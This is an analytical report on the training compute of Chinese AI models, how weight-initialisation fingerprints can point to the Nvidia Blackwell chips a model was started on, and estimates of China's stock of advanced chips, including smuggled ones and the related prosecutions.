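Reinforcement learning is the biggest unknown for recent models. It was small for DeepSeek's R1, whose training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of V3's pre-training hours. Its share of the arithmetic was probably even lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time moving data. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, R1's training would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, under 2% of V3's pre-training.

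Moonshot appears to have done far more reinforcement learning with K3, judging by its 51 million sandboxes. The compute also depends on the length of each attempt, which can be short or extremely long. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. If Moonshot used every sandbox for one attempt of 50,000 tokens and trained on all of them, reinforcement learning would add about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of K3's pre-training compute under the middle assumption. With attempts of 500,000 tokens, which K3's million-token context would allow, it would add about as much as pre-training. Moonshot has not published the average length. It also used some of the sandboxes for testing and may have discarded many attempts, both of which would lower the total.

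No leading Chinese developer is known to have disclosed how much compute it used to generate synthetic data. The amount is probably modest unless the developer discards most of the text. Generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of K2 takes about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute for pre-training K3 on 35 trillion tokens. A larger model would use more compute, as would one that reasons at length before producing each usable example. If another company's model generated the text, the computation ran on that company's chips and would not appear in any account of the developer's own hardware.

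The formula also leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and stretches of training that a developer had to repeat, as DeepSeek did with V4. It doesn't count calculations that chips repeat to avoid storing the results, which is common when memory is short. These repeats may have been substantial for LongCat-2.0, which was trained with little memory.

These omissions all make the estimate too low, so a pre-training estimate for K3 is best read as a minimum for its total training compute, if the assumed token count is right.

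### Closed models

ByteDance's main Doubao models are closed, meaning people can use them over the internet but cannot download the weights. An outsider then knows neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens.

Outsiders can guess a model's size from its price or from how fast it produces text, but both also depend on the provider's hardware, software and target profit margin. Even with K3's total parameters and number of experts known, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put the active parameters at half the true figure, which would have halved a compute estimate too. For a fully closed model, even the total may be unknown. If Doubao had between 20 and 200 billion active parameters and was trained on between 15 and 60 trillion tokens, the formula would give between 1.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fortyfold range.

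Hardware information can at least set an upper limit on training compute. The planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 B200s could do about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, ten times the middle estimate for K3. That would be the limit for a single 90-day run on that cluster, and ByteDance might use the cluster for many smaller jobs instead. No public information connects the cluster to a particular version of Doubao.

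When both methods fail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This assumes that the developer used compute about as efficiently as the other models' developers did, which people dispute in the case of Chinese companies.

### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Models* is the largest public collection of training compute estimates. It covers more than 3,500 models released since 1950, with notes on how Epoch AI arrived at each figure. Epoch AI grades most entries by how far off they might be, and expects the true value to lie within the stated range nine times out of ten.

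| Grade | Expected accuracy | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | Reported figures, or an estimate with one mild assumption such as utilisation |
| Likely | Within 10 times | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | An important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | Within about 30 times | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | Partial hardware details, test scores or leaks |

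Epoch AI's grades are more cautious than their names suggest. A "Confident" estimate of K3's compute could not show whether the model was above the EU threshold. A "Speculative" estimate could mean that K3 took anywhere from a fifth of V3's compute to six times the American reporting threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate fourfold, so the estimate would count only as "Likely". A single grade also covers compute, parameters and training text, and reflects whichever is least certain. K3's published parameter count could therefore carry a low grade because nobody knows how much text Moonshot used.

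By these standards, V3 and K2 are easy cases. The range for K3 above is narrower than a "Confident" entry requires, but it depends on an assumption about the training text that Moonshot could disprove by publishing a single number. For a closed model like Doubao, "Speculative" is about the best rating an estimate can get.

Coverage of Chinese models is harder to judge. Epoch AI's analysis of its database as of 7 January 2025 included 2,233 models with both a date and a compute figure. It classed 485 of them, or 22%, as developed in China, meaning that at least one organisation behind the model had its headquarters there. These figures do not show how many Chinese models were missing. Epoch AI acknowledged that coverage "may still be worse" for them despite a focused effort, because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites. It thought the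 problem was limited among the largest models. The snapshot also predates nearly all the models discussed here.

Epoch AI now finds new models partly through an automated weekly Google search and aims to add major ones within about two weeks. This process should catch a launch as prominent as K3's, but it would be more likely to miss a model that a developer announced only on a Chinese platform or used only internally.

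Gaps of this kind could distort comparisons between countries. From the same snapshot, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for models from elsewhere. Another reasonable fit to the Chinese data gave a factor of 3.5 and shortened the time China would need to reach the level of the other models from two years to a year and a half. Both fits used the ten largest Chinese models at each date, so missing or badly wrong estimates for a few large closed models could have changed the result.

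## Can a model's weights show which chips were used?

A model's weights can sometimes identify the hardware, whereas a compute estimate cannot, because a training run takes the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. Before training starts, a chip fills the new model with random numbers, in an arrangement that depends on the chip's design. Some of those numbers remain in the files that developers publish. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, used them to work out which type of chip had generated them. In the group's report of 12 November 2026, DePue matched the starting numbers of six recent Chinese models to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

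### How a chip leaves a pattern

Training cannot start with every weight at the same value, because many of them would then change in step and stay identical. Software therefore gives each weight a small starting value that looks random, a step called initialisation. An algorithm called Philox calculates these values from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequences, so developers can repeat an experiment exactly.

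PyTorch, the software that most developers use to train models on Nvidia chips, divides this job among many parallel workers, known as threads. Each worker has its own sequence of random numbers and places them at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* relays a simplified example from DePue. With 48 workers, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in a table of weights. With 40 workers, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. The first 40 positions are identical in both tables because they hold the first number from each of the first 40 workers. The tables differ from position 41 on, which holds the 41st worker's first number in the 48-worker table and the first worker's second number in the 40-worker table.

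On a real chip, the number of workers depends on the number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives 2,048 workers per unit on both Hopper and Blackwell chips when the table of weights is large.

| Chips | Processing units | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
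| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

This arrangement is the initialisation fingerprint. An investigator who recovers the number of workers can divide it by 2,048 to get the number of processing units, which identifies the group of chips. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding rests on this one inferred number. Memory and link speed do not affect it, so DePue cannot tell a B200 from a B300, or a lawfully bought H800 from a smuggled H100.

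### Why some starting values survive

Training changes nearly all of the starting values, but a model's vocabulary usually includes reserved symbols that never occur in the training text. Each symbol has its own row of weights, and a row the model never uses can keep its starting values down to the last binary digit.

Training changes other weights so much that they only faintly resemble their starting values. With enough weights, even a faint resemblance is easy to detect. A correlation of only 0.05 between the starting and published values of a million weights would be 50 standard deviations above chance.

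Researchers have also found traces of the seed in other ways. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes language models that favour some tokens over others before any training because of their random starting weights. The seed determines which tokens these are, and the preference remains detectable throughout later training. The paper's test, SeedPrints, averages each model's outputs over many inputs, identifies the tokens it favours most, and uses them to judge whether two models share the same starting point. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that text can be traced to the model that wrote it even when the models learned from the same data. A different random seed can be enough to make their text distinguishable.

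Both papers make it more believable that a model's random starting weights leave lasting traces, but neither method identifies which chips were used. DePue's method needs the raw weight values and their positions, so it does not work on closed models such as ByteDance's main Doubao models.

### The search for a match

DePue did not know the seeds, so the search had to cover seeds and layouts together. It tried about six trillion combinations and compared the values each would have produced with those in the published weights.

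With so many attempts, some combinations will fit fairly well by luck. DePue measured each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above chance, and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. This estimate is reasonable. If accidental matches follow a bell curve, about one in 800 billion exceeds 7 sigma, so six trillion attempts should produce several above 7 but probably none above 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and DePue's weakest reported test reached 20.

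DePue then tested the recovered settings on weights that the search had not used, and they matched again. Settings that fit the first weights by chance would have failed this test, so luck is not a serious explanation for the matches. If the finding is wrong, the cause is more likely a mistake in the method or other hardware that produces the same layout.

### Tests on known models and physical chips

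DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and every result matched the disclosure. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's technical report says one phase of the model's training used the GB200, and the method gave a count of 152 processing units, the same as for Kimi K3. Twenty-four correct results are good evidence, but they don't show that errors are very rare. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

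In the most convincing test, DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran unmodified PyTorch with that seed on a Hopper H100 and a Blackwell B300. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values in V3, and the B300 could not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

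For V4-Flash, the result was the reverse. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit, and the H100 reproduced none. Of the other 24 rows, 16 closely resembled the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. Some press accounts give 461 matching rows because they include the 16 close ones. Changing the seed by one broke the match, as did changing the number of processing units or workers.

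The two models share a seed, so the seed cannot explain why each matched a different chip. This result would be hard to get if DeepSeek had started both models on the same generation of hardware.

The physical test of Kimi K3 was smaller. DePue rented a GB200, and it reproduced all 13 of the preserved rows tested. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, describes the match as a very high correlation, which is a weaker standard than the exact match for V4-Flash. DePue did not report physical tests for the other four Blackwell models, so their identification depends on the computer search.

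### Which models match which chips

Each of the four developers had released a Hopper model before its first Blackwell one.

| Developer | Latest earlier model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell | Blackwell chips that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
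| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

Five of these six models were trained from scratch. The sixth, K3.1-Pro, is K3 with further post-training and has the same seed. DeepSeek released its two V4 models in the same month but started training them on different Blackwell products, so it probably had access to at least two sets of machines.

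A fingerprint also gives a latest possible date for access to the chips, since initialisation comes before training. DeepSeek must have had access to Blackwells before April 2026, probably by the start of the year given how long pre-training takes. Ant released its two models two months apart. If training Ling-3.1-flash took two to three months, as DePue assumes, Ant started it at about the time it released the Hopper model or earlier, so it may well have been using both generations of chip at once.

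Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code, from June 2026, on weights from its Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. This is probably because Moonshot added a new component, whose starting values came from whichever chip it was using by then. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* wrongly generalised from this case, reporting that most of the models came from a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell chips. K2.7-Code is the only mixed model DePue identified.

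DePue found Hopper patterns in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, StepFun and the phone maker Xiaomi. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 showed no Nvidia pattern.

A Hopper pattern does not show that a developer lacks Blackwells. Tencent reportedly rents Blackwells near Osaka, yet its newest model with readable weights matches Hopper. Tencent may use the Blackwells to serve customers or to train models it has not released. A model built on earlier weights also inherits their fingerprint. If Moonshot had done all the extra training for K2.7-Code on Blackwells without adding a new part, the model would have looked as if it had been trained only on Hoppers.

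### Could the chips have come from AMD?

DePue identified only one alternative, the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. It has 304 processing units, but its owner can configure it to use fewer. DePue tested a physical MI300X with 148 and then 152 units active, and it reproduced both Blackwell layouts.

Another difference between the chips settled the question for V4-Flash. Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results for some of the random values, and DePue found 377 such values surviving in V4-Flash. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result, none matched AMD's and 14 matched neither.

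DePue could not apply this test to the other five models but considers AMD very unlikely, because a developer would have had to configure its chips in the same unusual way across the whole initialising cluster. This argument is fair but a little weaker for the four models with the 152-unit pattern, because splitting each MI300X's 304 units in half would produce that number. Reaching 148 would take a stranger setting. For V4-Pro, the case against AMD is also stronger because DeepSeek was demonstrably using Nvidia Blackwells for its sister model.

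Even if the chips came from AMD, the developers would still have needed restricted hardware, because the United States also controls exports of the MI300X to China. Investigators would have to trace AMD's sales instead.

### From the first chip to the training cluster

The fingerprint shows which type of chip generated a model's starting values. That the same type then trained the model is an inference. DePue says in the summary that the evidence supports this "without proving" it, and the report's main table lists the chip each model "was started on". But DePue also said the six models read as "Blackwell-trained", and much of the press coverage followed that wording. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, wrote that the weights reflect the chips "used to train them", but later in the article added that Nvidia chips may not have done all of the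 training.

The inference is reasonable because training software normally generates the starting values first, on the chips that will do the training. The 24 known models also support it, because DePue's readings of the starting hardware matched the training hardware each developer had disclosed. But companies that disclose their hardware may have simpler arrangements than a Chinese developer that combines chips from several sources.

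A developer can generate a model's starting values on one cluster, save them, and train the model on another. Generating the values takes very little computation compared with training. Even K3's 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, would fit in the memory of 20 GB300s, and a smaller machine could have produced the values in parts. The fingerprint alone is therefore consistent with a developer that had a few dozen Blackwells and thousands of other chips.

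However, a developer with only a few Blackwells would have had little reason to use them for initialisation, which any chip can do quickly. It is more likely that each of the five runs began on a Blackwell cluster and used it for at least the early part of pre-training. There is much less reason to think that Blackwells did all the work, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easy to move to other chips, and neither would normally change the rows that preserve the fingerprint. Starting V4 on Blackwells would also be compatible with Huawei's statement that its chips did some of the training.

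The fingerprint does not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether the developer's access was lawful. All five runs began before the American rule on remote access took effect in November 2026.

### How many chips?

DePue also estimated how many Blackwells each run needed, using training compute rather than the fingerprints. DePue calculated each model's training compute from its size and amount of training text, then divided it by what one chip could do in the time available. DePue assumed 35% utilisation and a training time of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

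Press accounts give two sets of results. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Unemployment Labs revised the report on 12 November, which may explain the difference. The last column below shows the higher figures, which iXBT reported.

| Model | Range in the report | Best estimate in the report | Figure in other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 to 8,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 4,500 |
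| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 to 6,500 | 1,100 to 1,650 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 to 4,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 | |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 to 2,000 | 500 to 600 | |
| All five | | 6,600 to 9,250 (sum) | about 12,000 |

Barik, in The Indian Express, gives a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000 for the higher total. The two sets of figures are compatible, since the higher figures for K3 and V4-Pro fall well within the report's ranges.

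Different guesses about how much text K3 was trained on could explain the whole gap between the estimates. If each chip is rated at 2,500 trillion FLOP per second, a cluster of 2,000 GPUs running for three months, or 3,000 running for two, would do about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation. This is enough to train K3 on about 22 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens instead, as Cunningham assumed, the same calculation gives 3,200 to 4,800 GPUs, a range that includes the higher estimate of 4,500. Neither estimate is clearly better without Moonshot's token count.

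DePue points out that the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But this is a weak test because the calculation assumes values that almost exactly match V3's disclosed figures, which imply a utilisation of 35% at 16-bit speed and a run of just under two months. It could be much further off for a model whose developer used a different number format, lost weeks to failures or trained for five months. The Vanguard reports that the researchers are not confident in their chip counts.

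The total is even harder to interpret, because it adds up runs that took place at different times. If two developers rented the same cluster one after the other, the total would count its chips twice. It also leaves out experiments and failed attempts.

DePue's cost figures have the same weaknesses. They use a price of about $70,000 per GPU, which comes from the reported cost of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million according to the report, or $200 million to $300 million according to accounts with the higher chip counts. These are purchase costs, and a developer that rented the GPUs for three months would have paid much less. DePue also suggests that the developers have probably spent billions of dollars on restricted GPUs, which goes well beyond what the weights can show.

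### Who has checked the work?

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have independently checked the results, but those researchers have not given their names publicly. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, and DePue used to work for one of them, so anonymous support from their staff does little to reassure a sceptic.

Accounts differ on how much of the code is available. Kasanmascheff wrote that DePue offers the scripts, the selected rows and the test outputs to reviewers on request. Soha described the code as public but cited a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found that the public collection covered only five sets of weights. V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro were missing, so the collection could include at most four of the six Blackwell models. Both may be correct if DePue published some of the material and kept the rest for reviewers.

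The method may become less useful for future models now that developers know about it, and some existing models already have no readable trace. But developers cannot change the copies of V4-Flash and K3 that people have already downloaded, so outsiders can still test DePue's main results. Repeating the tests need not be expensive, since PyTorch is free and DePue used a rented chip for the K3 test. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

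## How many advanced chips can Chinese developers draw on?

At the end of 2025, China probably had advanced chips equivalent to between 1.5 and 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, and smugglers may have supplied anywhere from a fifth to more than half of that stock. Its size matters because Chinese developers could hardly have trained a model like Kimi K3 at home with only a few thousand advanced chips. They also use chips in other countries, but there appears to be no national count of those.

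### Converting chips into H100s

These totals are in H100-equivalents, because a simple count would treat slow and fast chips alike. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, converts chips by their 8-bit speed, so an A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100 and an H20 as about 0.15. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases implies that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 its 16-bit speed would give.

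The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. This matters most for the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.5 million chips, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Because the H20 has fast memory, it is much better at running a finished model than the conversion suggests.

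### Adding up the national total

Publicly alleged smuggling totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts this at roughly a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Excluding H20s, that supply is about a million, consisting of Chinese-made chips and other legal imports, such as the H800s of 2023.

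Domestic production has grown since then, but the forecast of up to 3.5 million Chinese-made chips for 2026 is hard to convert into H100-equivalents because the chips vary so much in speed. A Huawei Ascend 910C is about 76% as fast as an H100, while the Iluvatar chip in Li and colleagues' mixed-cluster tests is about 10% as fast. Depending on the mix, 3.5 million chips could add between 340,000 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The 1.6 million of these expected from Huawei would equal 1.2 million H100s if they are all complete 910Cs, but only 600,000 if the forecast counts the two processors inside each 910C separately.

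Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. Chinese developers also rent capacity abroad, and only individual deals indicate how much. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would be equivalent to about 82,000 H100s. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle would be equivalent to 100,000 H100s if the GPUs are Hoppers and about 230,000 if they are B200s.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Basis |
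|---|---|---|
| H20s imported legally | about 220,000 | Almost $18 billion of imports, 2024 to April 2025 |
| Other legal imports and Chinese-made chips | about 1 million | Remainder of the 1.2 million, through 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI's model, through 2025 |
| Total in China, end of 2025 | about 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) | Sum of the rows above |
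| Chinese-made chips, 2026 | 340,000 to 2.7 million | Forecast of up to 3.5 million chips of unknown mix |
| Rented abroad | 180,000 to 310,000 in two deals | ByteDance and Tencent only |

The range for the total is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. Counts that include only verified computing systems are lower. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used such data from Epoch AI, warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

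### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the same quantity, one based on evidence of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China and the other on evidence of chips resold on the grey market inside China.

Epoch AI collected twelve cases of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total in H100-equivalents. Employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly diverted about 141,000, and up to 111,000 are missing from the known sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

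Epoch AI then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for each uncertain input. The main steps can be followed with central values:

1. Discount the individual cases. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and counting the smaller cases in full leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents.
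2. Allow for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80%, which leaves about 150,000.
3. Scale up for smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%, so the 150,000 become 600,000.

The full simulation gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the result most and has the weakest basis. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that investigators discover more smuggling than they stop, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. With the central values above, a rate of 10% would mean 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 60% would mean 250,000 and 80% would mean 190,000, so the discrepancy affects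 only the low end of the estimate.

Epoch AI estimated the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass such sellers. Its median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This method could count the same chips twice if sellers trade with each other.

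Averaging the two sets of simulated results produced the published median of 660,000 and range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrowed the range, so its low end is higher than that of either estimate alone. This narrowing is reasonable only if the two methods have different errors. Several cases are used as evidence in both estimates, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built a 2025 estimate on that figure, and Epoch AI calculated that the two estimates together come to 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's resale model also follows CNAS. Three groups of analysts found the same approach sensible, but their agreement is weaker support than three separate measurements would give.

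At the median estimate, smuggled chips make up about 35% of the Chinese stock, with the other 1.2 million coming from legal and domestic sources. The smuggled share is 19% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, and has not yet extended the estimate to 2026.

### The prosecutions

The Super Micro indictment supports several different totals for the servers diverted to China. American prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, called Company-1, which passed servers on to China. The only amount they specify for China is $510 million, which allegedly went there in April and May 2025. They also say that Company-1 diverted "most" of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction. By Epoch AI's conversion, $510 million of servers is about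 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the 141,000 in its list of cases. Epoch AI notes that courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations it uses.

The US Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes a recent case in which prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer, of conspiring to send more than $300 million of servers to China with false papers. One shipment of 27 servers allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before it reached a buyer in China.

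At Super Micro's prices, Lui's servers would come to about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's April list does not include them. If Lui shipped them before 2026, they are an example of the undetected smuggling the estimate is meant to allow for.

Singapore has charged four people and four companies with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. It does not enforce American export controls, so its cases concern fraud, and a conviction would not by itself show that the servers reached China.

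### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's chips are harder to count because the company rents computing power to Chinese companies and is also under investigation for smuggling. The chips belong with capacity rented abroad if they stayed in Malaysia, but with smuggled chips if they went to China.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. More suspiciously, Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 found server racks without their GPUs, according to a Straits Times report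 cited in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*.

Reports give very different totals for Megaspeed's business, partly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Period | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia chips | Up to October 2025 | The New York Times |
| At least $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware | 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg |
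| $4.6 billion | Imports by its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, alone | December 2024 to December 2025 | Financial Times |
| About $7.5 billion | GPUs bought by a wider network of companies | Mostly 2023 to 2025 | The Information |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and other entries | 2024 and 2025 | Reuters |

Many readers got the oldest figure from Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The headline treats the whole $2 billion as smuggled, but the article says that Megaspeed either re-exported the chips or made them available to Chinese companies, and making them available could have been legal.

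The two figures of $4.6 billion may describe largely the same shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* instead lists $4.6 billion for Megaspeed and another $2 billion for its subsidiary Speedmatrix, so adding these may count some imports twice. The article also reports The Information's claim that Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed, helped move 240,000 banned chips to China. Reuters could not verify the claim. If it were true and did not overlap with other cases, Epoch AI's documented total would rise from 282,000 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents. The Information described mostly H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch AI assumes that Megaspeed's missing chips are mostly Blackwells.

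Reuters' total comes from 110 entries in Megaspeed's internal records, which The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists in some detail. The total is much too high as a measure of hardware because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. For example, two entries almost certainly concern the same machines, about 45,000 H100-equivalents in all. In the first, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million in July 2025. The price suggests that each module is a rack of 72 GPUs. At 2.5 petaflops (quadrillion FLOP per second) per GPU, the order would provide exactly 44,820 petaflops. In the second, for $1.1 billion, Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is promised exactly 44,820 petaflops.

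Apex also appears to have provided much of the money for hardware that, on paper, it would rent. Its deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems work out to about $3.4 million per unit, slightly more than Speedmatrix's price for a GB300 module. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* calls the $1.52 billion an order, but Reuters' detailed list describes it as a refundable deposit. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, and the records do not show hardware reaching China.

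Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. In December 2025, Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* says the New York Times reported that large shipments to Speedmatrix continued for another eight months, and that Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted them.

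On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the entity list. Its filing cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The department can list a company based on risk, so the listing does not establish that any of them diverted chips. Alibaba denied ever diverting chips.

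### What trade records can show

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in official statistics twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain why the shortfall is in Malaysia's figures. Chinese importers have little reason to hide restricted chips from customs, because selling them is legal in China. Malaysian exporters do have a reason to hide them, and since July 2025 have also needed a permit to send such chips abroad, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

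At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If China recorded black-market prices, which can be twice as high, the number would be nearer 90,000. Either would be a large part of Epoch AI's 660,000. But importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia without Malaysia recording an export to China. So although the gap makes large-scale smuggling more believable, it is a poor measure of its size.

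Searching for named chips gives much smaller numbers. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), by an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the shipments would amount to about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months.

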